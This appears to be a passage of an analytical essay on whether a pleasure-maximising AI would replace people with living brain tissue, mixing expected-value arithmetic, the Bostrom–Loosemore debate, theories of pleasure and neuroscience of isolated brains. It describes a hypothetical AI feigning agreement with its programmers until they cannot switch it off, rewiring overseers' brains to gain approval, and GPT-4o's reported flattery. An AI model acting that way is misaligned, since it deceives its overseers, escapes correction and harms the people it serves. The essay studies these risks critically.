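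| System | Power for each | Number that one megawatt runs | Pleasure each must yield to match whole people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole person | 100 W | 10,000 | The same as a person |
| Brain without a body | 20 W | 50,000 | 1/5 of a person's |
| Piece of tissue | 0.2 W | 5,000,000 | 1/500 of a person's |

If each system uses c watts and scores h, R watts can support a total score of R × h / c. The optimiser therefore chooses the system with the highest h / c, even if that system's total pleasure is small. Suppose the available power could support either 10,000 people or five million pieces of tissue, each with 1/400 of a person's pleasure. The tissue would produce as much pleasure as 12,500 people, so the optimiser would choose it.

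Under a marker objective, the advantage could be far larger. If the objective counts hotspot activity and a piece contains all the hotspots, each piece can score as much as a person, so tissue outscores whole people by a factor of 500. A piece that is one percent of a human brain has a volume of about a dozen cubic centimetres. Berridge and Kringelbach extrapolate from rats that a human hotspot may be around one cubic centimetre, so a piece could hold several if the optimiser brought them together.

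With an experience objective, the optimiser has to consider whether the tissue feels anything, which nobody knows. Let p be the optimiser's estimate of the chance that it does, and suppose that a piece that feels anything feels as much as a person. The expected total is then 5,000,000 × p for tissue and 10,000 for people, so tissue has the higher expected total when p is greater than 0.2 percent (10,000 / 5,000,000).

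If the optimiser put the chance that the tissue feels anything at 2 percent, the tissue's expected total would equal the pleasure of 100,000 people. The optimiser would give up 10,000 people who certainly feel pleasure for tissue that, by its own estimate, is 98 percent likely to feel nothing. Having many pieces doesn't reduce the risk, because they are all alike and either all of them feel or none do.

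The optimiser gambles everything because it maximises the expected total. If it maximised the expected square root of the total instead, it would hedge. If it had to divide the power between people and tissue, and put the chance at 2 percent, it would spend about 17 percent of the power on tissue and keep about 8,300 people.

The 0.2 percent threshold also applies only when the alternative to tissue is whole people. If a brain without a body felt as much as a person, the optimiser would prefer 50,000 brains to 10,000 people, and it would choose tissue over the brains only if tissue had more than a 1 percent chance of feeling.

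The biggest omission from the sum is life support. The heart, lungs, liver and kidneys keep the brain alive, and they account for much of the 80 watts that removing the body seems to save. Machines would have to pump and filter the brain's blood, supply oxygen and sugar, control its temperature and keep out infection. If these machines used 80 watts per brain, removing the body would save no power. If each piece of tissue needed L watts of support, the threshold for preferring tissue to whole people would rise from 0.2 percent to (0.2 + L) percent. At 5 watts the threshold would be 5.2 percent, and at 99.8 watts tissue would have no advantage. One machine could serve many pieces, so a capable optimiser would probably keep L well below that.

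Other omissions make tissue look worse than it is. People need farms, houses and heating as well as food, and average energy use worldwide is more than 2,000 watts per person. At 2,000 watts per person, the threshold without life support would fall to 0.01 percent. The calculation also ignores the energy needed to grow the tissue, which would matter less the longer the optimiser expected to run it, and the energy needed to give the tissue something to enjoy. The 1 percent figure is a round number used to simplify the arithmetic, not an estimate of how much tissue pleasure needs.

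Arithmetic like this can't establish what a real AI would do. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model would need to test the argument that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. One requirement is that the model must not treat concepts such as "humans" and "happy" as basic objects, because the argument depends on how hard they are to define in physical terms. The megawatt example fails this requirement because it starts with people and units of pleasure. It shows that tissue would be far more efficient than whole people if it produced pleasure, but it can't show that anyone's attempt to define happiness would lead a machine to choose tissue. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the extinction claim is true, and they suspect that a model good enough to test it would be extremely hard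 to analyse.

### Would an intelligent machine notice the mistake?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, rejects these scenarios as incoherent. Most people would doubt the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains so that they were happiest sitting in bottles. Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it produces the same plan.

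Loosemore blames the scenarios on the assumption that an AI would reason with explicit statements, calculate which plan best meets its goal, and treat the result as beyond question. He calls this last feature the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that an intelligent machine would know that it makes mistakes, that its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. So when its programmers told it that the dopamine drip was not what they intended, it should take this as evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. He expects that a machine with this contradiction between its knowledge and its design would rebuild itself to weigh many weak considerations at once, as he thinks human brains do.

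Bostrom replies that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would care about their intentions only as a means to its own end. For example, it might study what they wanted so that it could pretend to want the same thing until they could no longer switch it off. Similarly, people who use contraception may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but knowing this doesn't make them want children.

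Loosemore's argument works better against mistaken beliefs than against badly chosen goals, because a machine that knows it is fallible has good reason to improve its reasoning but not to change its goal. An optimiser with an experience objective might wrongly believe that a piece of tissue was in bliss, and its programmers' doubts could be useful evidence. An optimiser with a marker objective may have no false belief to correct. It could know exactly which neurons were firing and what the programmers had wanted, and their protests would not change the score.

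Loosemore does find a gap in one of Yudkowsky's replies. One proposed safeguard is code that checks the machine's plans against its programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky replied that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check before it acts would rewire anyone before checking. The answer depends on the design. Rewiring the programmers is an effective strategy for a machine that maximises approval, but a machine that needs approval before every action would need it for the rewiring too. So perverse instantiation isn't inevitable in every design, but somebody has to build the safeguard because intelligence alone doesn't supply it.

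It also matters whether a machine acquires its goals before or after it learns. According to *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, early writers on AI safety worried that a machine might improve very quickly and unpredictably once it started to learn. Its designers would therefore have to set its goals first, and couldn't use its understanding of a word like "happiness" to do so. Deep networks don't seem to improve this abruptly below human level, so developers can let one learn what people mean by happiness and then draw on that knowledge when they shape its goals. This makes Loosemore's objection stronger than it was in 2014, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will adopt the goal its developers had in mind.

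### A poor theory of wellbeing

Some of the examples look perverse partly because they start from such a narrow idea of what is good for people. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, suggest replacing happiness with a richer measure from psychology. One candidate, PERMA, covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Another, subjective wellbeing, combines frequent good feelings, infrequent bad ones and satisfaction with life. An electrode in a person's pleasure centre might give her plenty of positive emotion, but it's hard to see how it would give her relationships or achievements.

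This is a good objection to the electrodes and a better one to the tissue, since 1 percent of a brain can't have friends. But an optimiser might still produce the five elements with fewer resources than an ordinary human life uses. If the measure only requires people to believe they have friends and achievements, false beliefs would score as well as true ones. If it requires the real things, the programmer has to define friendship and achievement for a machine, and she meets the same difficulty she had with happiness. A programmer who chose PERMA would also have largely stopped defining happiness as a brain state.

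Aliman and Kester agree that a better theory isn't enough. A machine told to make all people flourish might kill everyone, or carry out a genocide, hidden from the survivors, until the few people left were all flourishing. They argue that such a goal is flawed because it measures only the people who exist in the outcome. It leaves out how people today react to that outcome and to the steps that lead there, although those reactions are the reason anyone calls it perverse. They call this mistake the "perspectival fallacy" of utility assignment.

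The choice between 10,000 people and five million faintly pleased pieces of tissue has the same structure as a well-known puzzle about population. The puzzle compares a future with 10 billion people whose lives are very good to one with 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely acceptable. Maximising total wellbeing can favour the larger population, a result that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

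They propose scoring the whole change, including the action that causes it, by how it affects the people judging it. They suggest using virtual reality to help people experience possible futures before rating them. Most people would presumably rate a future in which a machine replaced them with tissue low, so this would discourage that plan. However, it relies on the ratings staying honest when a powerful optimiser has a reason to influence them, and on people understanding futures that may be very unlike anything they know. It also replaces the brain-state objective with something closer to informed approval.

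### How far does this apply to present AI?

Developers train today's leading AI models without giving them a written formula for happiness. They first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. They then train it on examples of good replies, and use ratings of its own replies, from people or other models, to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Often a separate program learns to predict these ratings. Its output is the closest thing in this process to the measure h, but it estimates approval of a reply rather than anyone's pleasure.

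Training strengthens whatever tendencies produced good ratings, which might be a habit of helping people, a tendency to please them, or something harder to describe. The trained model therefore doesn't necessarily have high ratings as its own goal. Bostrom's programmer, by contrast, writes a goal and gets a machine that pursues exactly what she wrote. *Superintelligence* also discusses machines that learn their values, but in its best-known examples somebody put the goal into words.

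*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a forum post, presents an essay in which the AI company Mechanize complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The hens and the symmetrical clones are analogies, and they provide no evidence about which goals training produces. But the efficiency argument is about what follows if a very capable machine maximises a particular quantity. Evidence about present models could show that such a machine is unlikely to exist, which would make the argument less urgent but not invalid.

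Existing AI models already show a much milder gap between what users approve of and what is good for them. *AI friends too cheap to meter*, a newsletter article, attributes the flattery of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to training that rewarded it for thumbs-up ratings from users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about AI companions, which together have hundreds of millions of users. Developers typically train models to win people's approval in brief interactions, whereas worries about emotional dependence and reduced human contact are mostly about heavy use over longer periods. The evidence is disputed, and some studies find that companions improve people's mood or reduce loneliness.

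A flattering chatbot is closer to Kahneman's cold-water experiment than to Bostrom's electrodes, because in both the chatbot and the experiment people may approve of something that isn't good for them. The chatbot can influence what its users believe and how they spend their time, but keeping only part of a user wouldn't help it get thumbs-ups, and it still needs a person to give them. A much stronger optimiser of thumbs-ups might not need a person at all, since it could generate the ratings itself.

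Developers may also be able to avoid building an AI that maximises any long-term quantity. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, and that its most important motivations are those that make it reject opportunities to go rogue. These motivations could be imperfect without causing a disaster. Yudkowsky is much less tolerant of error. In a passage IEET quotes, he compares a goal system that is 90 percent right to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar to him.

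Both could be right, because they describe different kinds of AI. A slightly wrong definition of happiness would be dangerous in an AI that maximised it with no other restraint, but might lead only to bad advice in an AI that refused to operate on anyone's brain without permission.

The existing systems closest to Bostrom's scenario are probably the robots and brain stimulators that engineers are designing to use brain signals, rather than chatbots. These devices are far too weak to carry out the scenario.

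## Does pleasure need a subject with desires and beliefs?

The megawatt calculation took as given the probability that a piece of tissue feels pleasure. An optimiser with an experience objective would have to estimate that probability, and the estimate depends partly on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a way of feeling, a very small part of a mind might be enough to produce it, but if it consists in wanting something, the optimiser also has to keep whatever does the wanting.

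Suppose Nora is enjoying a song by her daughter's band when a machine starts removing parts of her mind. It first removes her autobiographical memory, so she no longer knows that she has a daughter or that she has heard the song before. It then removes language, so the lyrics become mere sounds. Finally, it removes her ability to prefer the song to silence, though she still hears every note. Philosophers disagree about when her pleasure ends because they have different views of what pleasure is.

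### Pleasure as a way of feeling

On the simplest theory, pleasure is a feeling with a quality of its own. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who described "a certain definite feeling called pleasure" found in every kind of pleasure and always the same. If Moore was right, the song causes Nora's pleasure but isn't part of it. Losing her memory may weaken the pleasure, since some of it came from pride in her daughter, and losing the lyrics may weaken it again. But as long as some of the feeling remains, she has pleasure, even when she no longer prefers the song to silence. An optimiser could remove the song too, if it could produce the feeling another way.

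The standard objection, called the heterogeneity problem, is that pleasures don't seem to have a feeling in common. Parfit compared the pleasures of quenching a strong thirst, hearing music, working out a hard problem and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no quality they all shared.

On one view, pleasantness is a dimension of experience rather than a separate feeling. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's comparison of pleasantness to loudness. A violin and a pneumatic drill sound nothing alike, but both have a loudness. Similarly, a taste and a joke could both be pleasant without sharing a sensation. Philosophers call this kind of pleasantness hedonic tone.

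The hedonic-tone theory requires the optimiser to keep slightly more than Moore's does. Just as loudness can't exist without a sound, pleasantness presumably can't exist without a pleasant experience. The optimiser could replace Nora's song with a hum, but it couldn't remove every experience and keep only the pleasantness. It could still remove her memory, language and preferences.

Sizer complains that saying all pleasures "feel good" adds little to what we already knew, though she allows that an account based on feeling may not be able to go any further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) suggests that paying close attention to a feeling may weaken it, so people who search their experience for a common quality could miss one that is there. This makes the heterogeneity problem less serious, but it isn't evidence that a common quality exists. Pleasure may also be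 several kinds of experience rather than one, in which case an objective that counted them all equally would favour whichever took the fewest resources to produce.

It is hard to accept that Nora could still feel pleasure when she doesn't care at all whether the song continues. If pleasure were only a way of feeling, it would also seem a coincidence that animals pursue it rather than avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that evolution could in principle explain why they do, perhaps by building on feelings that already accompanied good nutrition. Pleasure and pursuit would then normally go together, but a machine might be able to separate them.

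### Pleasure as wanting an experience

Attitude theories explain pleasure by what a person wants or favours. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2006) argues that a sensation is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it, and uses counterexamples to make this claim more precise.

Heathwood concludes that a sensation is a pleasure at a given moment exactly when its subject wants, at that moment and for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring. These conditions exclude cases in which someone gets what they wanted without pleasure. Someone who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't pleasant, so the sensation must be wanted for its own sake. An adult may long for the taste of a cereal he loved as a child and then find it far too sweet, so it isn't enough to have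 wanted the sensation beforehand. A man may wish he were smelling roses while he is smelling them without realising it. He gets no pleasure from this because he wants a kind of smell, not the particular sensation he is having.

By this definition, Nora's pleasure survives the loss of her memory and language but ends when she can no longer favour the song. The optimiser must keep a sensation, a subject who is aware of it, and a desire directed at it. The subject needn't be a person, and Heathwood explicitly includes animals such as rats. The subject also needn't have plans, because the desire is about what is happening now.

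An optimiser could exploit this definition by changing the desire instead of the sensation. Parfit, who held a similar view, thought a pleasure is greater the more its subject wants it. If so, a mind that intensely wanted to hear a constant hum would get more pleasure from the hum than most people get from music.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers, a recent critic of the theory, asks what it could mean to desire something you know you already have. Heathwood replies with the case of a man whose dirty car is standing in the rain. When someone assumes he would rather have it in the garage, he says he wants it right where it is, because the rain will wash it. This seems enough to show that people can want what they have.

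Carruthers also thinks the theory is backwards, since people want experiences because they are pleasant, and wanting them isn't what makes them pleasant. Heathwood accepts that his view is less intuitive here. He can say that Nora put the song on because she expected it to be pleasant, which on his theory means she expected to want the sound while hearing it. But he has to deny that, once it is playing, she wants it because it is pleasant. He thinks the theory makes up for this by explaining what very different pleasures have in common.

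Other attitude theories may require more of a mind. Fred Feldman thinks pleasure is an attitude towards a state of affairs, like belief, and need not involve any feeling. On his view, the subject must be able to conceive of the state of affairs but need not be able to put it into words. He thinks his dog Pippin does this when she wags her tail at the prospect of a ride in his truck. If he is right, Nora can take pleasure in the song without language, and stops only when she can no longer welcome it.

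Sizer doubts that mice and human infants have thoughts of this kind, though they seem capable of pleasure. She points out that a person absorbed in music probably isn't thinking "I am glad that I am listening to this", and that the thought might interrupt the enjoyment. If Feldman's attitude required sentence-like thoughts, Nora's pleasure would probably end when she lost language. If the attitude is only a wordless welcome, his theory becomes hard to distinguish from the hedonic-tone theory.

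The philosopher Bennett Helm requires still more, because he holds that a pleasure is a felt evaluation that depends on a larger pattern of a person's concerns, emotions and motives. On this view, Nora's pleasure might end as soon as she lost her memory, if she lost her concerns with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a baby seems to enjoy nursing before it has any such pattern, and that dying people can still feel pleasure and pain after they have lost theirs. These strong counterexamples make Helm's theory a weak basis for expecting an optimiser to keep whole people.

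### Is the wanting itself felt?

In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz ask whether the attitude that makes an experience pleasant has a feeling of its own. If it doesn't, and is only a disposition to keep the experience going, two people could have exactly the same experiences but differ completely in how much pleasure they get.

In an example from Pallies and Dietz, Bob loses his job, gets caught in freezing rain and breaks a toe. His girlfriend leaves him, and he cries himself to sleep. Bob has a twin whose day feels exactly the same, including the self-loathing. If the attitude that makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant is itself unfelt, the twin could have the opposite dispositions, and his day would be extremely pleasant. Pallies and Dietz find this impossible to make sense of.

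An optimiser that accepted such a theory could make Bob's day count as blissful by changing only his dispositions. He would still cry himself to sleep, and his day would feel the same to him. Anyone who chose an experience objective because they cared about how people feel would surely consider this a failure.

Alternatively, the attitude might always come with a feeling, such as attraction. Bob and his twin could then no longer feel exactly the same, but all pleasures would have to include feelings of attraction, which would bring back the heterogeneity problem. Pallies and Dietz argue that both families of theory face this problem and that any solution available to one is available to the other, so they don't think it refutes attitude theories.

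Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to pursue it, and accepts that the two feel different. This seems to commit him to the view that attraction is a felt attitude. If he is right, the machine can't remove Nora's attraction to the song without changing her feelings. Moore and Heathwood could then agree that her pleasure had ended, and disagree only about whether it had consisted in the feeling or in the attraction.

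### Enjoying a song and being pleased about it

Nora enjoys the sound of a song and is also pleased that her daughter's band is playing it. Philosophers call the first a sensory pleasure and the second a propositional pleasure, because the second is about a fact, or something she takes to be a fact. To illustrate the difference, Heathwood describes being pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series while feeling no pleasant sensations.

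Propositional pleasure, or being pleased that something is so, requires thoughts about a world. Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* quotes Heathwood's view that it means wanting something to be so while believing that it is. Once Nora has forgotten her daughter, she can't be pleased about her daughter's band, although she may still enjoy the sound. Without language, she might still have simpler pleasures of this kind, such as being pleased that the music has started again.

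An optimiser that had to produce propositional pleasure would need to keep a mind that can hold beliefs, and a belief about a daughter's band requires some understanding of daughters and bands. But the belief needn't be true. A mind that wrongly believed its daughter was famous could be just as pleased as one that was right, so the optimiser would have no reason to provide a real daughter.

Smithies doubts that desire and belief are enough for pleasure. He imagines Barbara, who is watching a game and asks the bartender not to change the channel. She wants to watch and knows that she is watching, but depression has left her numb and she feels no pleasure. She keeps watching because she hopes to start enjoying the game, so Heathwood could reply that she doesn't want to watch it for its own sake. But someone with depression might want to watch the game for its own sake and still feel nothing.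 Smithies instead explains desire in terms of pleasure, so that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when you imagine it. If he is right, pleasure is more basic than desire, and Nora could lose her desires and still feel pleasure.

Attitude theories also have trouble with good moods, which often don't seem to be about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that pleasure could be a general openness to experience that only sometimes attaches to an object. If so, an optimiser could keep Nora's good mood without any song, sensation of sound or thought for her to be pleased about.

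### Does liking without wanting refute desire theories?

In the rodent experiments, animals that had stopped wanting food still showed liking, and increased wanting did not increase liking. Both results look like counterexamples to the view that pleasure consists in wanting.

The usual reply is that wanting, in the neuroscientists' sense, isn't what these philosophers mean by desire. Heathwood discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though nothing about doing so appeals to him. He also discusses Parfit's addict, who wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection that is neither pleasant nor painful. Both have a desire in the sense that they are disposed to act, but neither needs to be attracted to what he does. The dopamine-driven pull towards a reward could be a desire of this kind.

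The neuroscientist Berridge draws a related distinction between dopamine-driven wanting and cognitive wanting, which is directed at goals, depends on memories and expectations, and relies less on dopamine. *The Addict in Us all* similarly contrasts the desires behind addiction with desires that follow a person's considered beliefs about what is valuable, such as a desire to pursue a certain career.

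The reply answers the simplest version of the objection, because the experiments count against identifying pleasure with dopamine-driven pursuit, and Heathwood doesn't do that. But he can't rely on cognitive wanting instead, since a rat tasting sugar probably has no considered beliefs about the sugar's value, and neither does Nora once her memory and language have gone. He needs the wanting to be an attraction to a sensation while it is happening, and the rat experiments didn't measure any such attraction separately from liking.

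His evidence that rats have the right kind of desire is also weak. In 2006 he pointed out that we readily say a rat runs to a trap because it desires the cheese. But extra dopamine increased behaviour like running for a reward in mice without increasing their liking. The rat's facial reactions would be better evidence of attraction, but they are also the evidence for liking. If attraction is just liking under another name, the theory no longer explains pleasure in terms of anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry, that philosophers can exclude every unpleasant craving only by building pleasure into their definition of desire.

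Sizer concludes instead from the neuroscience that "pleasure" covers two systems, one behind the excitement of pursuit and the other behind the satisfaction of getting something. Buddhist commentators made a similar distinction long before. In their example, a hot and weary traveller in the desert feels one kind of joy when he sees a pool of water in a shady wood, and a calmer pleasure when he rests after using it. An optimiser would have a reason to keep the pursuit system if its objective counted both pleasures, but not if it counted only the calm one.

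### What an undecided optimiser would keep

An optimiser that couldn't tell which theory was right might keep some abilities in case pleasure requires them. Suppose it gave a 60 percent chance to a theory on which feeling is enough for pleasure and a 40 percent chance to one on which attraction is also necessary. Tissue with the feeling alone would have 60 percent of the expected pleasure of tissue with both. Adding attraction would be worthwhile if it increased the resources needed for each piece of tissue by less than two-thirds, since 1 / 0.6 is about 1.67.

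Keeping memory and language is harder to justify in this way. If the optimiser gave only a 5 percent chance to a theory on which pleasure requires them, it would keep them only if they added less than about 5 percent to the resources needed. They would probably add far more, because they depend on large parts of the brain.

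## How much living brain tissue does pleasure need?

Pleasure may need neither language nor autobiographical memory, but something still has to produce it. An optimiser with an experience objective therefore has reason to find the smallest piece of living brain that can produce pleasure. An isolated piece of brain cannot report what it feels, so the evidence comes from people and animals that have lost parts of their brains, and from brain tissue that surgeons and experimenters have cut off from the body.

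### What people and rats can lose

Surgeons performed lobotomies on thousands of people in the 1950s, removing or disconnecting most of the prefrontal lobe. According to Berridge and Kringelbach, the operation impaired patients' judgement but, as far as anyone could tell, left most of their capacity for pleasure intact. Much wider damage in one later patient destroyed the orbitofrontal cortex, the front of the insula, part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala. This patient still reacted normally to favourite people and to frightening syringes, and reported "a strong feeling of happiness" at working on games with the researchers.

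A person can apparently lose the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula and still feel pleasure, even though both areas contain hedonic hotspots that amplify pleasure in rats. Damage to the hotspot in the nucleus accumbens doesn't reduce liking in rats either. The known exception is the hotspot at the rear of the ventral pallidum, where damage or temporary silencing with a drug turns liking for sugar into disgust.

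Rats can make liking reactions even when the ventral pallidum is disconnected, which is evidence against the idea that pleasure happens there. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren, who had adapted the taste reactivity test for rats, reported that rats reacted with intense disgust after losing everything in front of the hypothalamus and thalamus, including the ventral pallidum. When they cut lower down, at the midbrain, and so disconnected the hypothalamus and thalamus as well, the rats still made liking reactions to sugar, so the rats that had lost more tissue reacted more normally.

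Berridge and Kringelbach explain this by supposing that the ventral pallidum normally restrains a disgust system in the hypothalamus and thalamus. If they are right, liking may depend on the ventral pallidum only while the disgust system is present. An optimiser might then be able to remove both without eliminating liking.

When a rat's brain is cut at the midbrain, only the brainstem still controls its face. Steiner, who described newborns' reactions to tastes, found similar reactions in infants with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain never develops, and these infants still responded differently to sweet and bitter. The brainstem alone can evidently produce the expression of liking, but this is poor evidence that it can produce the feeling, since rats with this cut can't even learn to dislike a taste that has made them ill.

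Injuries can also make brain areas look more dispensable than they are. If either of two areas can sustain pleasure without the other, a patient who loses only one of them will still feel pleasure, but a patient who loses both will feel none. An optimiser that discarded every area that some patient had managed without could end up with tissue that feels nothing.

### Children without a cortex

The hardest cases to dismiss are children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid where most of the cerebral hemispheres should be. Shewmon and colleagues described a six-year-old boy who had no cerebral tissue in front of the thalamus except small remnants of the temporal lobes. He smiled when people spoke to him and giggled when they played with him, and he reacted much more intensely to people than to his favourite toys or music. Berridge and Kringelbach also quote the neuroscientist Björn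 Merker, who observed that a familiar adult could build up a game with one of these children until the child went from smiling to giggling, and then to laughter and great excitement.

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), Merker argued that the upper brainstem is enough for a basic form of consciousness. This region combines information about where things are, what the animal needs and what it could do next. He thought experience arises from combining this information to choose an action, and that the cortex supplies much of the detail.

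Someone who thinks feeling requires a cortex can reply that the children's laughter consists of elaborate reflexes. Doctors often make a similar judgement about patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness. Graham (2018) explains in *Can they Feel?* that a painful stimulus can change these patients' breathing, heart rate and posture without causing conscious pain. Laureys and colleagues gave 15 such patients strong electric shocks to a nerve in the arm while a scanner measured their brain activity. The midbrain, thalamus and first cortical area for touch responded in every patient, but the activity spread no further. A study of seven other patients also found responses in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, which contribute to the unpleasantness of pain, but these areas had no working connection with higher parts of the cortex. Graham takes this as evidence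 that such patients are unlikely to feel pain.

The same reasoning can't refute Merker, because it assumes that feeling requires the higher parts of the cortex, which he denies. The children's behaviour is also a better sign of feeling than the patients' raised heart rates, because it depends on who is playing with them and develops over the course of a game. But flexible behaviour could occur without feeling, and the small remnants of cortex that some of these children have might do more than their size suggests.

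The six-year-old's case is puzzling even if Merker is right. If he had almost nothing in front of his thalamus, he presumably had no ventral pallidum, and rats with a similar loss treat sugar as disgusting. Perhaps a brain that develops without these areas organises itself differently, or perhaps the pleasure of company depends less on the ventral pallidum than the pleasure of taste does. In either case, if an optimiser removed an adult's cortex, the remaining brain might not work like one that grew without a cortex.

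### Half a cortex in deep sleep

Hydranencephaly leaves a brainstem with almost no cortex. Some surgical patients have the reverse, a large piece of living cortex disconnected from the brainstem. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) ask whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness", conscious without receiving sensory input or controlling any muscles.

Some patients come close to this with their whole brains intact. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammatory disease of the nerves, can cause paralysis so complete that it resembles brain death, and can block much of the information from the senses. Some people who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while paralysed. The anaesthetic ketamine can cut people off from their surroundings but leave them with vivid, sometimes terrifying experiences. So a brain can apparently keep feeling for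 a while with very little input or output, though all these brains had spent years connected to a working body.

The surgical patients are children with severe epilepsy. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the connections between the cortex of a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain, but leave that cortex in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere keeps working. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a teenager who, after this operation, attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. One hemisphere, together with the structures below it, is evidently enough for a rich mental life.

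It is much harder to tell whether the isolated hemisphere feels anything. Blauwblomme and colleagues scanned the teenager and a younger boy about three years after surgery. Little blood reached the isolated hemispheres, but activity in different areas still rose and fell together in the usual networks. A classifier trained on 45 patients, some minimally conscious and some showing only reflexes, rated the isolated hemispheres less likely to be minimally conscious than the connected ones. The networks are weak evidence of awareness, since they also persist under general anaesthesia and in coma.

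Electrical recordings are more informative. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes to record from ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region towards the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The later recordings took place 7 to 35 months after surgery.

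Colombo and colleagues measured how steeply the power of the signal fell from low frequencies to high ones. The fall is steep in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, when slow waves dominate, and shallower in wakefulness. After surgery, while the ten children were awake and watching cartoons or lying on a bed, the fall was steeper over the isolated cortex than over the matching cortex on the other side in all of them. Compared with recordings from 44 children without neurological problems, both awake and asleep, the connected cortex looked awake, while the isolated cortex looked as if it were between the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, of which the third is the deepest.

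Deep sleep doesn't always mean that a person feels nothing. In a large survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, people reported no conscious experience in about 70 percent of cases from the deepest stage, and some experience in the rest. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves. The isolated cortex had smaller and longer waves than a normal sleeping brain, and it lacked sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity. Colombo and colleagues think the whole pattern makes dream-like experience less likely, and they cautiously conclude that awareness is absent or reduced. Scalp electrodes could have missed small areas of more wakeful activity. The diseased cortex also showed slight slowing before the operation, so surgery may not explain all of the difference.

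The operation also cut the connected hemisphere off from the other hemisphere, but the connected hemisphere's activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues infer that the isolated cortex slowed mainly because it had lost input from lower structures, including the thalamus and brainstem. Bayne and colleagues describe two ways this input could matter. It might only switch the cortex on, in which case an optimiser could replace it with electrical or chemical stimulation. Or activity in the lower structures might be part of the experience itself, and then stimulating the cortex alone would never be enough to produce that experience.

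The size of the tissue also affects how active it is. In animal experiments, an isolated slab of cortex measuring 10 by 6 millimetres produced only sporadic activity, about once every 10 to 30 seconds. A slab of 30 by 20 millimetres kept producing slow waves, about one a second. A small piece of tissue might therefore need constant stimulation to stay active.

None of the isolated human cortex was connected to the accumbens or the ventral pallidum. Even if a future operation or drug woke it up, it might see or imagine things without enjoying them.

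### Brains outside the skull

An optimiser could avoid missing input from below by keeping the whole brain and discarding the body. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) took the first steps towards this with pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected 32 of the pigs' brains to a machine that pumped a warm, oxygen-carrying fluid through the arteries for six hours.

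The blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and the brains used oxygen at roughly the rate of living ones. Fewer cells died than in brains that received an ordinary fluid or no fluid at all. When the researchers cut slices from the hippocampus afterwards, individual neurons still fired in response to an electric current. But electrodes on the surface of the intact brains detected no organised activity.

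This doesn't show that an isolated brain can't regain awareness, because the fluid contained drugs that suppress neural activity. Preparing the slices washed these drugs out, which may be why single neurons could fire although the whole brain was silent. Vrselja and colleagues were also trying to avoid awareness, so they had anaesthetics ready and planned to cool the brain if organised activity appeared.

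The experiment illustrates a risk of defining happiness at the level of cells. The pigs' neurons were alive, well supplied and spontaneously exchanging signals, but there was no sign of any feeling. An objective that rewarded healthy neurons in a hotspot, or even some activity at their synapses, could give a brain like this a high score.

Other isolated brains have kept more of their electrical activity. Bayne and colleagues cite experiments in which guinea-pig brains, cooled but not given drugs to suppress their activity, still passed signals along chains of neurons and changed the strength of the connections between them. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024) describes isolated brains perfused with a warm, blood-based fluid. Some had a liver in the circuit, which helped to protect the neurons and the electrical activity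 of the cortex. This makes a brain without a body look more demanding to maintain, since the optimiser would have to provide whatever the liver was doing.

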